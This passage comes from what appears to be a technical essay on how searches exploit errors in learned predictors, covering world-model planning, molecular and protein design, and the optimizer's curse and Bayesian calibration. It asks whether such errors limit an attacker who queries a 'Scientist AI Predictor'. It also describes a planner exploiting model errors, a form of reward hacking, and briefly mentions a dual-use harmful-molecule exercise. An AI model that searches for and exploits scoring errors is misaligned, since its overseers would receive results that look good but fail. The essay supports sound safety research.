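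The experiment also shows that prediction errors have more influence as a search continues. On Wall at round 10, an average of 85 per cent of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates was reflected in their true costs. By round 20, this had fallen to 44 per cent. This is probably because the candidates become more alike as the search narrows, so the real differences between them shrink and the model's errors determine the ranking.

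Most of the gap on Wall came from one fault in the training data, which the model's ordinary validation error had not revealed. In the published data, the images show the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions show it moving only one. The model learned both and underestimated by half how far an action changes the agent's position, and the planner exploited this with actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, its success rate rose to 0.82 and it lost only 5 per cent of solved problems. A different model also had a large gap on Reacher, a task where the planner controls the torques on an arm's joints, and lost 47 per cent of its solved problems.

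Tian and colleagues tested whether several warning scores could identify bad plans on Wall and Cube before they were tried. They measured how often a randomly chosen failing plan got a higher warning score than a working one, where guessing gives 0.5. The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, and no score did better than 0.63. The planner had optimised each plan's predicted path to look like success, so that path contained little evidence of failure.

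Limiting each action to the range in the training data reduced the losses on Wall from 52 to 37 per cent, but on Cube they stayed at 16 per cent. Only 3 per cent of the actions on Cube had been outside that range, and the failing plans mostly combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

### Checking a plan against its own prediction

The round-trip check in the table's last row fixes the planner without changing the world model. A second, small network takes two successive predicted states and estimates which action would lead from one to the other. If the plan contains ten units of movement but the predicted states shift by the amount that five units normally cause, the planner penalizes the plan.

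These world models predict one state for every five actions, and many sets of five lead to the same state. The second network can therefore recover only the sum of the actions, and the check compares sums. Write ĉ for a plan's predicted cost, r for its average squared mismatch and λ for the weight of the penalty. The planner then minimises

ĉ + λr.

It prefers a working plan to a failing one if

λ(r_fail − r_work) > ĉ_work − ĉ_fail.

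The check works if the mismatch is larger for failing plans than for successful ones, by enough to outweigh the higher scores the model wrongly gives the failing plans. It doesn't have to identify failing plans with any certainty.

On Wall, the check nearly doubled the success rate and reduced the losses from 52 to 10 per cent, which closed 84 per cent of the gap to the model with corrected data. On another world model, it raised a planner's success rate from 0.56 to 0.94. It added at most 3.1 per cent to the planning time. Planners that rarely lost solved problems did not improve significantly with the check, and the success rate of one fell from 0.67 to 0.52.

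The second network learned from the world model's existing training data, so training it required no new trials in the environment, though Tian and colleagues did use about 50 separate problems per task to set the penalty's weight. Part of the natural limit in these tasks was therefore a weakness of the search, which an operator could fix mostly with information that was already available. This method would be harder to use on the Scientist AI Predictor, which returns one probability for an outcome, because the operator would also have to ask about the intermediate stages of each plan.

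### Correcting the model with judgements of realism

Another approach is to correct the model where it is wrong. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, start from the observation that people easily notice when a simulated object passes through a wall, even if they could not program the correct physics. Their method shows a judge two simulated sequences, asks which is more realistic and adjusts the model to make the preferred one more likely. If ℓ(σ) is the log-probability that the model gives to a sequence σ, the method assumes that the judge prefers σ to σ′ with probability

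1/(1 + exp(ℓ(σ′) − ℓ(σ))).

The judge has to choose the more realistic option. If asked to pick the better route through a maze, a judge might choose one that cuts through a wall because it is faster, and this would teach the model to keep its mistake.

Each comparison carries little information. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models from scratch, they needed about a million comparisons to match training on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts with a trained model and collects comparisons mostly for situations where the model is uncertain.

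The tests of RENEW used mazes of four sizes, with 1,600 comparisons each. RENEW raised the share of transitions that the model predicted correctly from 83.8 to 96.5 per cent in the smallest maze and from 87.9 to 94.9 per cent in the largest. Across the four sizes, it removed between 54 and 78 per cent of the wrong predictions. Asking about randomly chosen situations helped less, raising accuracy to 89.7 per cent in the smallest maze and 93.2 per cent in the largest.

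This is weaker evidence about exploitation than it may seem, because Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the model's accuracy and uncertainty in these mazes, not whether plans did as well as predicted. The judge was a program that knew the true rules, so we don't know how well people would do. The researchers also target only obvious violations. A person can see that a wall is solid, but can't tell by looking which of two simulated wheat fields has the more realistic nitrogen uptake.

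### Which prediction errors spoil a plan

Removing half of a model's errors may help a planner a lot or not at all, depending on which errors are removed. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested this in *Not All Errors Matter*, using a small grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six numbers describe what matters for the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key. Six more describe distractions, such as a colour that stays the same throughout an attempt and an object that moves at random.

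Wang and colleagues built 48 models by adding controlled amounts of noise to the two groups of numbers, relevant and distracting, and trained seven more on data. One noisy model had a total prediction error of 0.151, all of it on the distracting numbers, and its planner succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Another had a total error of 0.152, mostly on the relevant numbers, and its planner succeeded 37 per cent of the time. Across all 55 models, the rank correlation with success was only −0.25 for total error, but −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers alone.

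Which details are relevant depends on the task. In a second version of the game, a colour that had been a distraction showed which of two goals was safe. A model with noise on that colour succeeded 82 per cent of the time, down from 97 per cent in the first version. Knowing that a predictor is accurate on average, or even that it worked well for another goal, therefore gives an operator only weak grounds to trust its scores for a new one.

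The strong correlation comes mainly from the 48 artificial models. Neither measure ranked the seven trained models reliably, and the trained model with the lowest relevant error succeeded only 4 per cent of the time. Averages can also hide errors in predicting a rare but essential event. One model learned from random movements, in which the agent hardly ever picked up the key. It predicted that the agent would still not have the key after picking it up, so every route through the door appeared to fail, and the planner never reached the goal.

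That failure is the reverse of model exploitation, since the model underrated the only kind of plan that worked. A predictor's low scores for good plans could hold back an attacker in the same way. The loss would go unnoticed because nobody tries plans with low scores.

### Looking further ahead and searching harder

The gap tends to grow with the planning horizon. Janner and colleagues found their Hopper model accurate enough to simulate 200 steps, but policies that learned from simulations that long did worse than those that learned from shorter ones, and 500-step simulations were too inaccurate to be useful. Single-step simulations kept much of the benefit of having a model. In Wang's grid world, noise on the relevant numbers did more damage as the planner looked one, two and then four steps ahead, while noise on the distractions did no damage at any depth.

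More search effort does not reliably help. When Tian and colleagues tripled the number of candidates per round, the success rate changed from 0.39 to 0.45 on Wall and from 0.64 to 0.59 on Cube, and neither planner improved significantly. A longer search would still have helped slightly if the errors had been independent and normally distributed, but on Wall it found worse plans. A real model's errors can therefore harm planning more than errors in that simple case.

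Stopping early partly solves the problem. The Wall planner recovered its peak of 0.56 when it stopped at a point chosen on separate problems, but it reached 0.76 with the round-trip check. An operator also can't tell from the predicted cost when to stop, and would have to execute plans to find out, as Tian and colleagues did.

### Broader data and fresh observations

Broader data shrink the gap. *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) shows this with Push-T, a simulated task where the planner has to push a T-shaped block onto a target. One set of models learned only from 206 demonstrations, while another also learned from about 6,000 short variations, which Pandya made by randomly altering the demonstrators' actions and recording what the simulator did next.

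On the demonstrators' own actions, the two sets predicted about equally well. On random actions, the extra data cut the error in the block's position from 14.8 to 7.1 pixels. The correlation between predicted and true rankings of candidate plans rose from 0.49 to 0.80, and the underestimate of the chosen plan's cost fell from 5.93 to 2.27. The planner's average coverage, meaning the greatest overlap between block and target during an attempt, rose from 43.8 to 78.4 per cent. Without the extra data, planning did worse than simply imitating the demonstrators, which gave the same networks 72.1 per cent coverage.

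Pandya also tested whether the planner's proposals or its scores limited its performance. Scoring the same learned proposals with the exact simulator raised coverage by 12.2 percentage points. Using the simulator only for the proposals produced no detectable gain. The Predictor does the scoring in the crop trial's loop, so this result suggests that a better predictor could help an operator more than a better proposal model would, although it comes from one task with one kind of planner.

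More data can also make a model reliable further from its training data. Janner and colleagues measured how fast their model's error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, and found slower growth when the model had more data. Their worst-case bound, taken literally, implies that the model should never be used, but a bound that includes the measured growth can justify short simulations. The additional data in both experiments came from a simulator, however, and outside simulation each of Pandya's 6,000 variations would require a real trial.

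Replanning with real observations limits the damage from the remaining gap. Even with the extra data, the model predicted that Pandya's chosen plans would make 10.9 pixels of progress over 12 steps, but they made 1.2. The planner still achieved its 78.4 per cent coverage because it carried out only the first step of each plan before observing again. On Wall, Tian's planner solved 54 per cent of problems with its first plan when it stopped after ten rounds, and 88 per cent once it could observe the result and plan again.

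Replanning does not always make up for a bad search. On Cube, the standard planner reached only 0.70 with replanning, and adding the round-trip check raised this to 0.81. Replanning also helps only when mistakes can still be corrected. A farmer who sees weak seedlings in May can change the watering, but has to wait until the next year to correct the sowing date or row spacing.

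## Do scientific predictors mislead the searches run against them?

In science, the plan is usually a design, such as the structure of a drug candidate or the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein. As in the crop trial, a generator proposes designs and a predictor estimates how active or bright each one will be. Testing a design is expensive because someone has to make the molecule and measure it in a laboratory, so many studies check designs against other models instead. This makes it harder to tell how many would work.

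### Why designs leave the training data

Like a planner that has to improve on past behaviour, a search for better designs has to go beyond the training data. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, point out that design would be easy if the data already covered the answer. They warn that even the predictor's estimates of its own uncertainty become unreliable away from the data. They add that researchers often validate new design methods by assuming that the predictor is always correct, which completely hides this problem.

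Fannjiang and Listgarten call their measure of the problem the oracle gap, "oracle" being their word for the predictor. If P(x) is the true chance that design x has the desired property and P̂(x) is the predicted chance, then

oracle gap = average of |P(x) − P̂(x)| over the designs that the search proposes.

If the predictions average 0.8 and the gap is 0.3, at least half of the proposed designs should work. The average is over the search's own proposals, so the same predictor can have a much larger gap for an ambitious search than for a cautious one. Fannjiang and Listgarten know of no good way to estimate the gap in practice.

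*Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, a review, describes a score's flaws as "relatively contained" when the score only ranks a finished list of designs, and as riskier when it steers the generator. The crop trial's loop is the riskier kind.

Searches can also exploit scores from physical simulations, such as docking programs, which estimate how well a molecule fits a protein. According to *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a generator may add long, flexible chains that touch more of the protein, which improves the docking score but makes the molecule a worse drug. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) reports a search that matched other methods' best docking scores with 10,000 evaluations instead of 400,000. But its top molecules were heavy and greasy, and scored poorly on a standard measure of drug-likeness.

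### Do other models agree with the winning scores?

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, looked for exploitation without making any molecules. They took three public data sets on whether molecules act on a particular drug target and randomly split each in half. They then trained three random forests, classifiers in which many decision trees vote on whether a molecule is active. A molecule's score is the share of trees that vote yes.

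The search was set up to raise the score from one classifier, the optimisation model, which was trained on half of the data. There were also two control models, one trained on the same half with a different random seed and one trained on the other half. A molecule whose features really make it active should score well on all three. If it scores well only on the optimisation model, the search has probably found a quirk of that model or its data.

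Three different search algorithms raised the optimisation score, but the control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting biases specific to the model and its data. They suggested stopping a search once the control scores stop rising. Doing so requires setting aside much of the data for the control model, which weakens the optimisation model.

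Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the pattern but disputed the explanation. They set aside a tenth of each data set before training, added close variants of those molecules to get smoother estimates, and compared the classifiers on them. The classifiers disagreed even on these molecules, which no search had chosen. On one data set, the molecules that the optimisation model rated highest, at 0.5 to 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the control model, which was trained on the other half of the training data.

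Langevin and colleagues then calculated the control scores to expect during a search if the classifiers kept disagreeing as they did on the molecules set aside. The control scores in the searches did not fall below the expected range. Each data set contained only 667 to 842 molecules, 40 to 140 of them active, so a classifier trained on a random half had few active examples to learn from.

They also built two tasks in which the classifiers agreed from the start. In one, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves of the data. In the other, they kept one of the original data sets but used larger forests that were less prone to fitting individual molecules. They started the searches from molecules like those in the training data, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a broad chemical database. The gap between the optimisation and control scores largely disappeared.

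This reply shows that better-matched predictors can greatly reduce the gap, but it does not rule out exploitation, as Langevin and colleagues acknowledge. Picking the highest scores from a set of ordinary molecules is also selection, so we should expect some overrating there too. For someone who relies on the top design, it makes little difference whether the search or the predictor causes the overrating. Pairing similar molecules gives the two halves nearly the same information, so models trained on them may well make the same mistakes.

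A molecule can also be poor even when the models agree on it. Even in the new tasks, one generator produced strange structures that no medicinal chemist would want, with repeated rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. All three classifiers were trained on ordinary molecules, so they had little basis for penalising such structures.

### Keeping the search near the data

If a predictor is reliable only near its training data, a search can give more weight to designs that resemble those data. Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, do this with Bayes' rule. They first fit a generative model to the training examples, which gives each design x a prior probability p(x). They then sample designs in proportion to

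P̂(x) × p(x).

Suppose an unusual protein has a predicted chance of success of 0.9, and a more ordinary one has 0.3 but is ten times as probable under the prior. Multiplying each prediction by its prior probability gives a ratio of 0.9 to 3, so the method proposes the ordinary protein about three times as often. A search that used only the prediction would choose the unusual one.

To test this, Brookes and colleagues needed the true brightness of any protein a search might propose, so they fitted a function to real fluorescence measurements and treated its output as the truth. Then they trained predictors on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth of the data, so that a successful search would have to go well beyond the training examples. They compared their method with seven others, allowing each 10,000 samples.

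The three methods that sampled designs without a prior found sequences with high predicted brightness but much lower true brightness, even though one of them took the predictor's uncertainty estimates into account. The method with the prior reached the highest true brightness, but the "true" values themselves came from a fitted model. Brookes and colleagues also note that a prior can mislead a search. A prior lowers the ranking of every unusual design, including any that would have worked.

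Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, use a strict cut-off instead. They measure a design's similarity to its nearest training molecule by dividing the number of structural features the two share by the number that either has. A design scores zero if this similarity is below a set level. Drug design involves several properties, each with its own predictor and training data, so a design must be similar enough to a molecule in every data set.

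If these levels are too strict, there may be no molecule that satisfies them all, but levels that are too loose offer little protection. Yoshizawa and colleagues therefore run the whole search repeatedly, adjusting the levels between runs to look for a combination that gives both high similarity and good predictions.

They tried this on candidates for a cancer drug, with predictors for activity, metabolic stability and the ability to cross membranes. The predicted values rose with or without limits. Without them, the designs drifted away from the training data and stopped resembling known drugs of this type. With limits, which settled at 0.66, 0.55 and 0.43 for the three properties, the designs kept a structure typical of such drugs.

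The search also rediscovered gefitinib, an approved drug that Yoshizawa and colleagues had removed from the predictors' training data. This is good evidence that a search confined to familiar chemistry can find a molecule that works. It is weaker evidence of invention, because the search was limited to designs that resembled known molecules. The generator may also have been trained on gefitinib, since it learned from some 224,000 molecules in a public database and the researchers describe removing approved drugs only from the predictors' data.

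They did not make any of the new designs, so we don't know how many would work, or how many from the unlimited search would fail. Similarity is also an imperfect guide to reliability, since a small structural change sometimes greatly alters a molecule's activity. And the limits become harder to meet as requirements are added. With 13 properties instead of three, most of the similarity levels the method found were low.

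### Retraining the predictor as the search moves

Fannjiang and Listgarten let the search move but retrain the predictor to follow it. They use no new measurements. They give each training example the weight

w = (probability that the search proposes it) / (probability under the training distribution),

so the examples that most resemble the search's current proposals count most. The retrained predictor may become worse elsewhere, but the search no longer needs it there. They report that this usually led to better designs and otherwise did no harm, and that it also improved the method of Brookes and colleagues.

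Reweighting the examples toward the region being searched reduces the effective number of examples, which is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each example. If only 20 of 1,000 examples fall in that region, and those 20 have equal weight while the rest have almost none, the predictor is in effect learning from 20 examples. It then has less bias in that region but more random error. If the search goes beyond all of the examples, reweighting them cannot supply the missing information.

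### Prediction intervals that allow for the search

Another approach leaves the search unchanged and reports how wrong each prediction might be. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) builds on conformal prediction, which uses any model's past errors to put an interval around each new prediction. Suppose a model has predicted the brightness of 99 proteins it was not trained on, and 90 of its errors were at most 0.3. For a new protein from the same source, the true brightness will then be within 0.3 of the prediction at least 90 per cent of the time.

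This works however poor the model is, but only if the new protein comes from the same source as the old ones, which is not true of a protein that a search chose for its high prediction. Fannjiang and colleagues correct for this by weighting each protein by how much more likely the search is to propose it than the original sampling was to produce it. The weights also account for the fact that a slightly different data set would have led the search to different proteins.

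A simplified version of the example shows how a search can make the interval useless. The 99 old proteins have an average weight of about 1. If the search is 12 times as likely to propose the new protein as the original sampling was, the new protein has 12/(99 + 12), or about 11 per cent, of the total weight. That is more than the 10 per cent the interval is allowed to miss, so the old errors can no longer rule out any value. The interval is still valid, but only because it covers every possible brightness.

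The fluorescence test in this work used real measurements. Two fluorescent proteins differ at 13 positions, and an earlier team had measured the brightness of all 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, at both a red and a blue wavelength. Fannjiang and colleagues could therefore look up the measured brightness of any design, though they added simulated measurement noise. They trained a simple model on 96, 192 or 384 random sequences and sampled designs in proportion to

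exp(λ × predicted brightness).

Setting λ = 0 selects sequences at random, and a larger λ more strongly favours sequences with high predictions. Each setting was run for 2,000 trials, with intervals intended to contain the true brightness 90 per cent of the time.

For blue fluorescence, the intervals came close to that target, with a highest coverage of 92.4 per cent. The search also found brighter sequences, as a considerable share of the designs reached a brightness of about 1.5 when λ was 4 or more, while most random sequences were below 0.5. The intervals widened as λ increased. With λ = 6 and only 96 or 192 training sequences, many intervals covered the full range of brightness in the data, so a designer could not have used them to tell whether a particular design would be bright.

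Red fluorescence was harder to predict than blue. Its predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but above λ = 2 the low end of a design's interval became less likely to beat one of the original proteins. The predictions alone would have given no reason to stop. For blue, the low end kept improving up to λ = 6. How far a search can safely go therefore differs even between two properties of the same proteins.

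This limit remained even with more data. In a second experiment, on a protein used in gene therapy, Fannjiang and colleagues had about 8.5 million measured sequences. At the strongest search setting, more than 17 per cent of the designs still received an infinitely wide interval.

The guarantee holds on average over designs drawn by a stated procedure, so it does not automatically apply to someone who draws a hundred designs and keeps the one with the best interval. That selection makes it a different procedure, and the weights would have to reflect it. The guarantee also requires that the original sampling had some chance of producing every design the search might propose.

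### From predicted hits to real ones

A design has to be made before anyone can test it. *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models* (2020) found that only 30.2 to 32.7 per cent of the molecules from searches with difficult objectives counted as synthesizable, depending on the training database. Adding an estimate of synthesizability to the objective improved some of the results. But that estimate also comes from a model, so a search may exploit it too.

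Prediction errors do not always make a search fail. Fannjiang and colleagues (2022) cite studies in which simple linear predictors helped to find enzymes that were more efficient or more heat-resistant than any in the training data. To know how much the errors hinder a search, we also need the hit rate, the share of tested designs that work in the laboratory.

If each design works with probability h, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n tested designs works is

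1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

With a hit rate of 10 per cent, 20 tests give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 18 per cent at a hit rate of 1 per cent. A predictor that is wrong nine times out of ten may therefore be very useful to a laboratory that can test 20 designs, but of little use to someone who can test only one.

However, designs from the same search are rarely independent. *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* warns that optimisation can reduce the chemical diversity of the results. If 20 similar molecules all score well because of the same error, they will probably all fail, and testing more of them will not help much. A hit rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many designs chosen by a chemist without the model would have worked, and how closely the successful designs resemble known molecules.

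Claims about misuse have the same gap in evidence. In a dual-use exercise published in 2022, a model predicted that many candidates would be harmful, but nobody made or tested them, so the share of false hits is unknown.

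## Would an ideal Bayesian predictor remove the problem?

An ideal Bayesian predictor would have a correct prior, update it exactly on the data and return the posterior. No real system does this, but if a planner ranked plans by such a predictor's scores, the winning plan would on average do as well as predicted, however long the planner searched.

### Why the winner no longer disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the average difference between the chosen option's true value and its estimate. If three options are equally good and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's estimate is 0.85 too high on average, according to corrected figures in Smith and Winkler (2007). If the true values lie 1 apart, the overestimate falls to 0.54, and the chance of picking the best option rises from 0.33 to 0.73. If they lie 3 apart, the overestimate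 is only 0.07. The curse is therefore worst when the options are nearly equal, as they often are late in a search.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start with a prior over the true values, update it with Bayes' rule and rank the options by their posterior means. The proof is short. Let D be all the data, μᵢ the true value of plan i, and

mᵢ = E[μᵢ | D]

its posterior mean. The planner chooses the plan with the highest posterior mean, which we can call plan w. Anyone who knows D can work out which plan is w, so the fact that w won adds no information about its value. Therefore

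E[μ_w | D] = m_w.

This holds for every possible D, so the average of μ_w − m_w over all data sets is 0.

Raw scores can also be right on average, but in a different sense. If we fix a plan's true value and collect new data many times, the plan's raw scores average out to that value. But a planner has only one data set and compares many plans, so it needs estimates that are right on average given that data, as posterior means are.

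The same proof works for any rule that uses only D, such as taking the cheapest plan with a score above 0.8. It also holds whether the planner compares ten plans or a million. In the crop trial's loop, an ideal predictor would calculate the answers to all ten thousand queries from one posterior, and the repeated queries would not inflate the winner's score. The proof would fail if the operator also used information that the predictor lacked, such as a neighbour's harvest. The winner might then do better or worse than predicted.

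### The two groups of plans again

In the earlier example with 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar plans, ranking by raw score selected an unfamiliar plan with a score of 6.79 and a true value of 1.36. A Bayesian who knows how reliable the scores are would multiply each familiar plan's score by 0.96 and each unfamiliar plan's score by 0.2. The highest posterior means are then about 2.98 for a familiar plan and 1.36 for an unfamiliar one, so the planner chooses the familiar plan and gets 2.98 on average, as predicted.

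The choice of plan improves as well as the prediction, with regret falling from 1.88 to about 0.26. Half the time the best plan is an unfamiliar one, but the data don't reveal which.

The Predictor returns the probability of reaching a goal, not an expected value, so each plan's uncertainty also matters. The table gives these probabilities for two goals, using the average posterior mean of the top plan in each group.

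| | Top familiar plan | Top unfamiliar plan |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 2.98 | 1.36 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Chance that the true value exceeds 2.5 | 99% | 10% |
| Chance that the true value exceeds 4 | about 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 600 |

The planner would choose the familiar plan for a goal of 2.5 but the unfamiliar one for a goal of 4, because no familiar plan is likely to reach 4. So even a perfectly calibrated predictor can lead a planner to choose a plan unlike those in the data when the goal requires an exceptional result. But the operator would know in advance that the plan was unlikely to succeed.

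### Ignorance in place of error

In this example, multiplying the unfamiliar scores by 0.2 removes the false hits and moves the search to familiar plans. Calibrated uncertainty therefore removes the natural limit, because an attacker with an ideal predictor would rarely waste a season on a plan that only looked good. But unless they were willing to gamble, they would mostly end up with plans that the existing evidence already supports.

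What still holds the attacker back is ignorance. The philosopher Brian Skyrms compares choosing an action now with choosing after a free experiment. If U_a is the value of action a, and e is the result of the experiment, the two choices are worth

now: maxₐ E[U_a]

after the experiment: E[maxₐ E[U_a | e]].

The second is never smaller than the first, because the decision-maker can always ignore the result. The difference between them is the value of the missing information.

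The station in the earlier example gives probability 0.8 to its water theory and 0.2 to its nitrogen theory. Extra watering has a 0.76 chance of working overall, and a 0.9 chance if the water theory is true. If extra fertiliser has a 0.3 chance of working under the water theory and a 0.9 chance under the nitrogen theory, its overall chance is 0.42, so the station should choose watering. If a free soil test could show which theory was right before the station chose, it would pick the matching plan and succeed with probability 0.9.

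The station therefore loses 0.14 through ignorance. To recover any of this, it has to run the soil test, because querying an ideal predictor further provides no new data. A better predictor can reduce an attacker's prediction errors, but the attacker still has to get any missing information from the world.

### When the prior is wrong

The proof above works with any prior, even an unreasonable one, because the expectation E uses the planner's own probabilities. It therefore shows only that the planner does not *expect* to be disappointed. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post about Smith and Winkler's article, points out that the guarantee fails if the planner's prior differs from the true one.

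A moderate mistake about the size of prediction errors can make the planner choose the wrong plan. Suppose the planner in the two-group example uses a standard deviation of 1 for errors on unfamiliar plans, when the true value is 2. It then multiplies the top unfamiliar score by 0.5 instead of 0.2, which gives 3.40. That beats the familiar plan's 2.98, so the planner chooses an unfamiliar plan worth 1.36. Any assumed standard deviation below about 1.13 leads to the same wrong choice.

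A bad prior can do more harm when there are more options. Suppose a station has an old wheat variety that it knows succeeds on 80 per cent of plots, and 1,000 new varieties that each succeed on 50 per cent. The station doesn't know the new varieties' success rates, so it treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and tries each variety on ten plots. With this prior, a variety that succeeds r times in ten has a posterior mean of (r + 1)/12. Nine successes give 0.83 and ten give 0.92, both higher than the old variety's 0.80.

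About 11 of the new varieties will do this well by luck. The station will almost certainly replace its good variety with one of them, expecting a success rate of at least 0.83 and getting 0.5. With only one new variety to consider, it would have made this mistake about 1 per cent of the time.

The data also show that the prior is wrong. If all success rates were equally likely, about 182 of the 1,000 varieties should have succeeded nine or ten times, but only 11 did. A hierarchical Bayesian analysis would estimate the prior from the whole set of varieties. Because the results look like those of 1,000 fair coins, it would move every estimate close to 0.5. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, Smith and Winkler used this approach, as did the post's author in an article a year later.

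Hierarchical analysis needs many options of the same kind, and it can't always separate real differences from errors. In the two-group example, the scores of the unfamiliar plans have a variance of 5. The planner can't tell from the scores alone whether the plans' true values have a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of 4, or the reverse. In the second case, a high score would be good evidence of a good plan. To find out, the planner would have to try some of the plans.

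Statisticians have also developed corrections that don't need a prior. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) constructs confidence intervals for an option chosen because it looked best, since the usual intervals are unreliable in that case. *Valuing Winners* compares several such corrections and finds that the best one depends on how much the options differ. Cross-fitting, which chooses the winner with one part of the data and estimates its value with another, works best when the options are similar. These methods improve the estimate of the winner's value, but they don't necessarily improve the choice.

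Exact updating also matters, because a trained network only approximates the posterior, and a search can select for the network's approximation errors just as it selects for errors in raw scores.

### Why a Bayesian expects to stay calibrated

Smith and Winkler's result is about the average over one choice. The classic result for a long series of choices is by the statistician A. P. Dawid. His paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) considers a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and learns the next day whether it rained. Someone else then picks a test set of days and compares the average forecast for those days with the share on which it rained.

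Someone testing a rain forecaster can pick the test days in any way they like, as long as they decide on each day before its weather is known. They might take only the days with a forecast near 0.9, or only Tuesdays after a storm. Dawid proves that if the test set keeps growing, the forecaster must assign probability 1 to the difference between the average forecast and the fraction of rainy days on the chosen days shrinking to zero. The result doesn't hold if the selection can depend on the outcome, because someone could then pick only the dry days.

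The theorem also holds when the forecaster chooses each day's event based on what has happened so far. It therefore applies to a station that plants according to the top-scoring plan each year, records the harvest, updates its probabilities and searches again. By its own probabilities, the station should expect plans rated 0.9 to work nine times in ten, even though it selected them all by search.

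The proof treats each forecast as a fair bet. Given everything known beforehand, the expected difference between the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) and the forecast is zero. No rule for choosing which fair bets to take can make them favourable or unfavourable, so the average difference tends to zero as the bets accumulate. The standard deviation of this average after n bets is at most 1/(2√n), or 0.05 after a hundred.

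*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that a forecaster who gets no feedback about outcomes can expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. The Scientist AI Predictor gets no feedback during a search, and the plans a search finds are often far from independent.

For example, suppose all 200 plans in a batch work if the water theory is true and fail if it is false. Each plan correctly gets a score of 0.8, but either all 200 will work or none will. Smith and Winkler's result still holds, because the average success rate over the two possibilities is 0.8. An attacker who tried 20 of these plans would have a one-in-five chance of 20 failures. They could avoid most of the wasted attempts by trying one plan first, because its result would show whether the others work.

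### No forecaster is calibrated in every possible world

Dawid found his theorem troubling. A coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, has to give probability 0 to being miscalibrated in the long run, however bad their record. But real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and no sensible one would be so sure of being calibrated. In a comment published with Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane gives the example of a person who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day, which is coherent but will soon prove wrong.

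Dawid also describes a case in which the forecasts really will be calibrated. If the true process is among the theories the forecaster considers, and the data can eventually identify it, the forecasts approach the true probabilities. The Scientist AI Predictor would likewise need a theory that describes the world correctly and has a reasonable prior weight, and data rich enough to favour that theory.

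Dawid doubted that any prior could guarantee calibration whatever happened, but left the possibility open. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled it out in a single page. For any forecaster, he imagines a world in which the true chance of rain depends on the forecast x:

true chance = x + ½ if x ≤ ½, and 1 − x if x > ½.

If the forecast is 0.3, the true chance is 0.8, and if the forecast is 0.9, the true chance is 0.1. The true chance never equals the forecast, so the forecaster is miscalibrated at every value.

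This rules out a guarantee for all possible worlds, but it gives little reason to expect forecasts of a wheat harvest to fail. Oakes's world has to respond to the forecast, and wheat grows the same whatever anyone predicts. People do respond to predictions, so the objection matters more for plans that depend on what other people will do. For physical processes, the more serious worry is that the predictor's theories are wrong about plans with little data behind them.

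Dawid thought that his paradox would be harmless for a statistical system, such as one for medical diagnosis, because its users rely on it only while it seems to work and can revise or replace it when its predictions fail. An operator could treat the Predictor the same way, but only after seeing enough of its predictions fail.

### Calibration on average is a weaker property

An ideal posterior is calibrated on every set of plans that a search might select, at least by its own probabilities. Developers are more likely to be able to show a weaker property, that a predictor is calibrated on average over a test set. A predictor with only this weaker property can be completely miscalibrated on the plans that a search selects.

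Suppose a predictor gives each of 100,000 plans a 0.9 probability of working, and 90,000 of them work. It is perfectly calibrated on these plans. To save water, the station then chooses the ten plans that use the least. If the 10,000 failing plans are the ones that use the least water, all ten will fail, because the station chose them by a criterion that the predictions did not account for.

The worst case depends on how selective the search is. If it keeps a share s of the plans rated 0.9, the fraction of kept plans that fail can be as high as 0.1/s, capped at 1. If the search keeps half of the plans, at least 80 per cent of those it keeps will succeed, and if it keeps a fifth, at least 50 per cent will. If it keeps a tenth or less, every plan it keeps could fail even though the predictor is calibrated on average.

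Dawid gives a similar example with weather. Suppose a forecaster treats rain on different days as independent and sets the probability of rain to the fraction of past days with rain. If it rains on half of all days, the forecast settles at 0.5 and is calibrated. But if wet weather tends to persist, it will rain on more than half of the days that follow a rainy day. Someone who selects only those days will find the forecasts too low.

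An ideal Bayesian predictor would avoid both mistakes. It would have learned that low-water plans fail, and scored them near 0 and the other plans near 1. Its scores would already account for any feature an operator could use to choose between plans, because the predictor has access to the same features. The practical question is how much of this protection a real predictor can offer.

### Calibration for many groups at once

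*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes an intermediate property called multicalibration, motivated by concerns about fairness. For example, a lender could predict that everyone in a poor community has the community's average chance of repaying a loan. These predictions would be calibrated for the community but would harm the members who were much more likely than average to repay.

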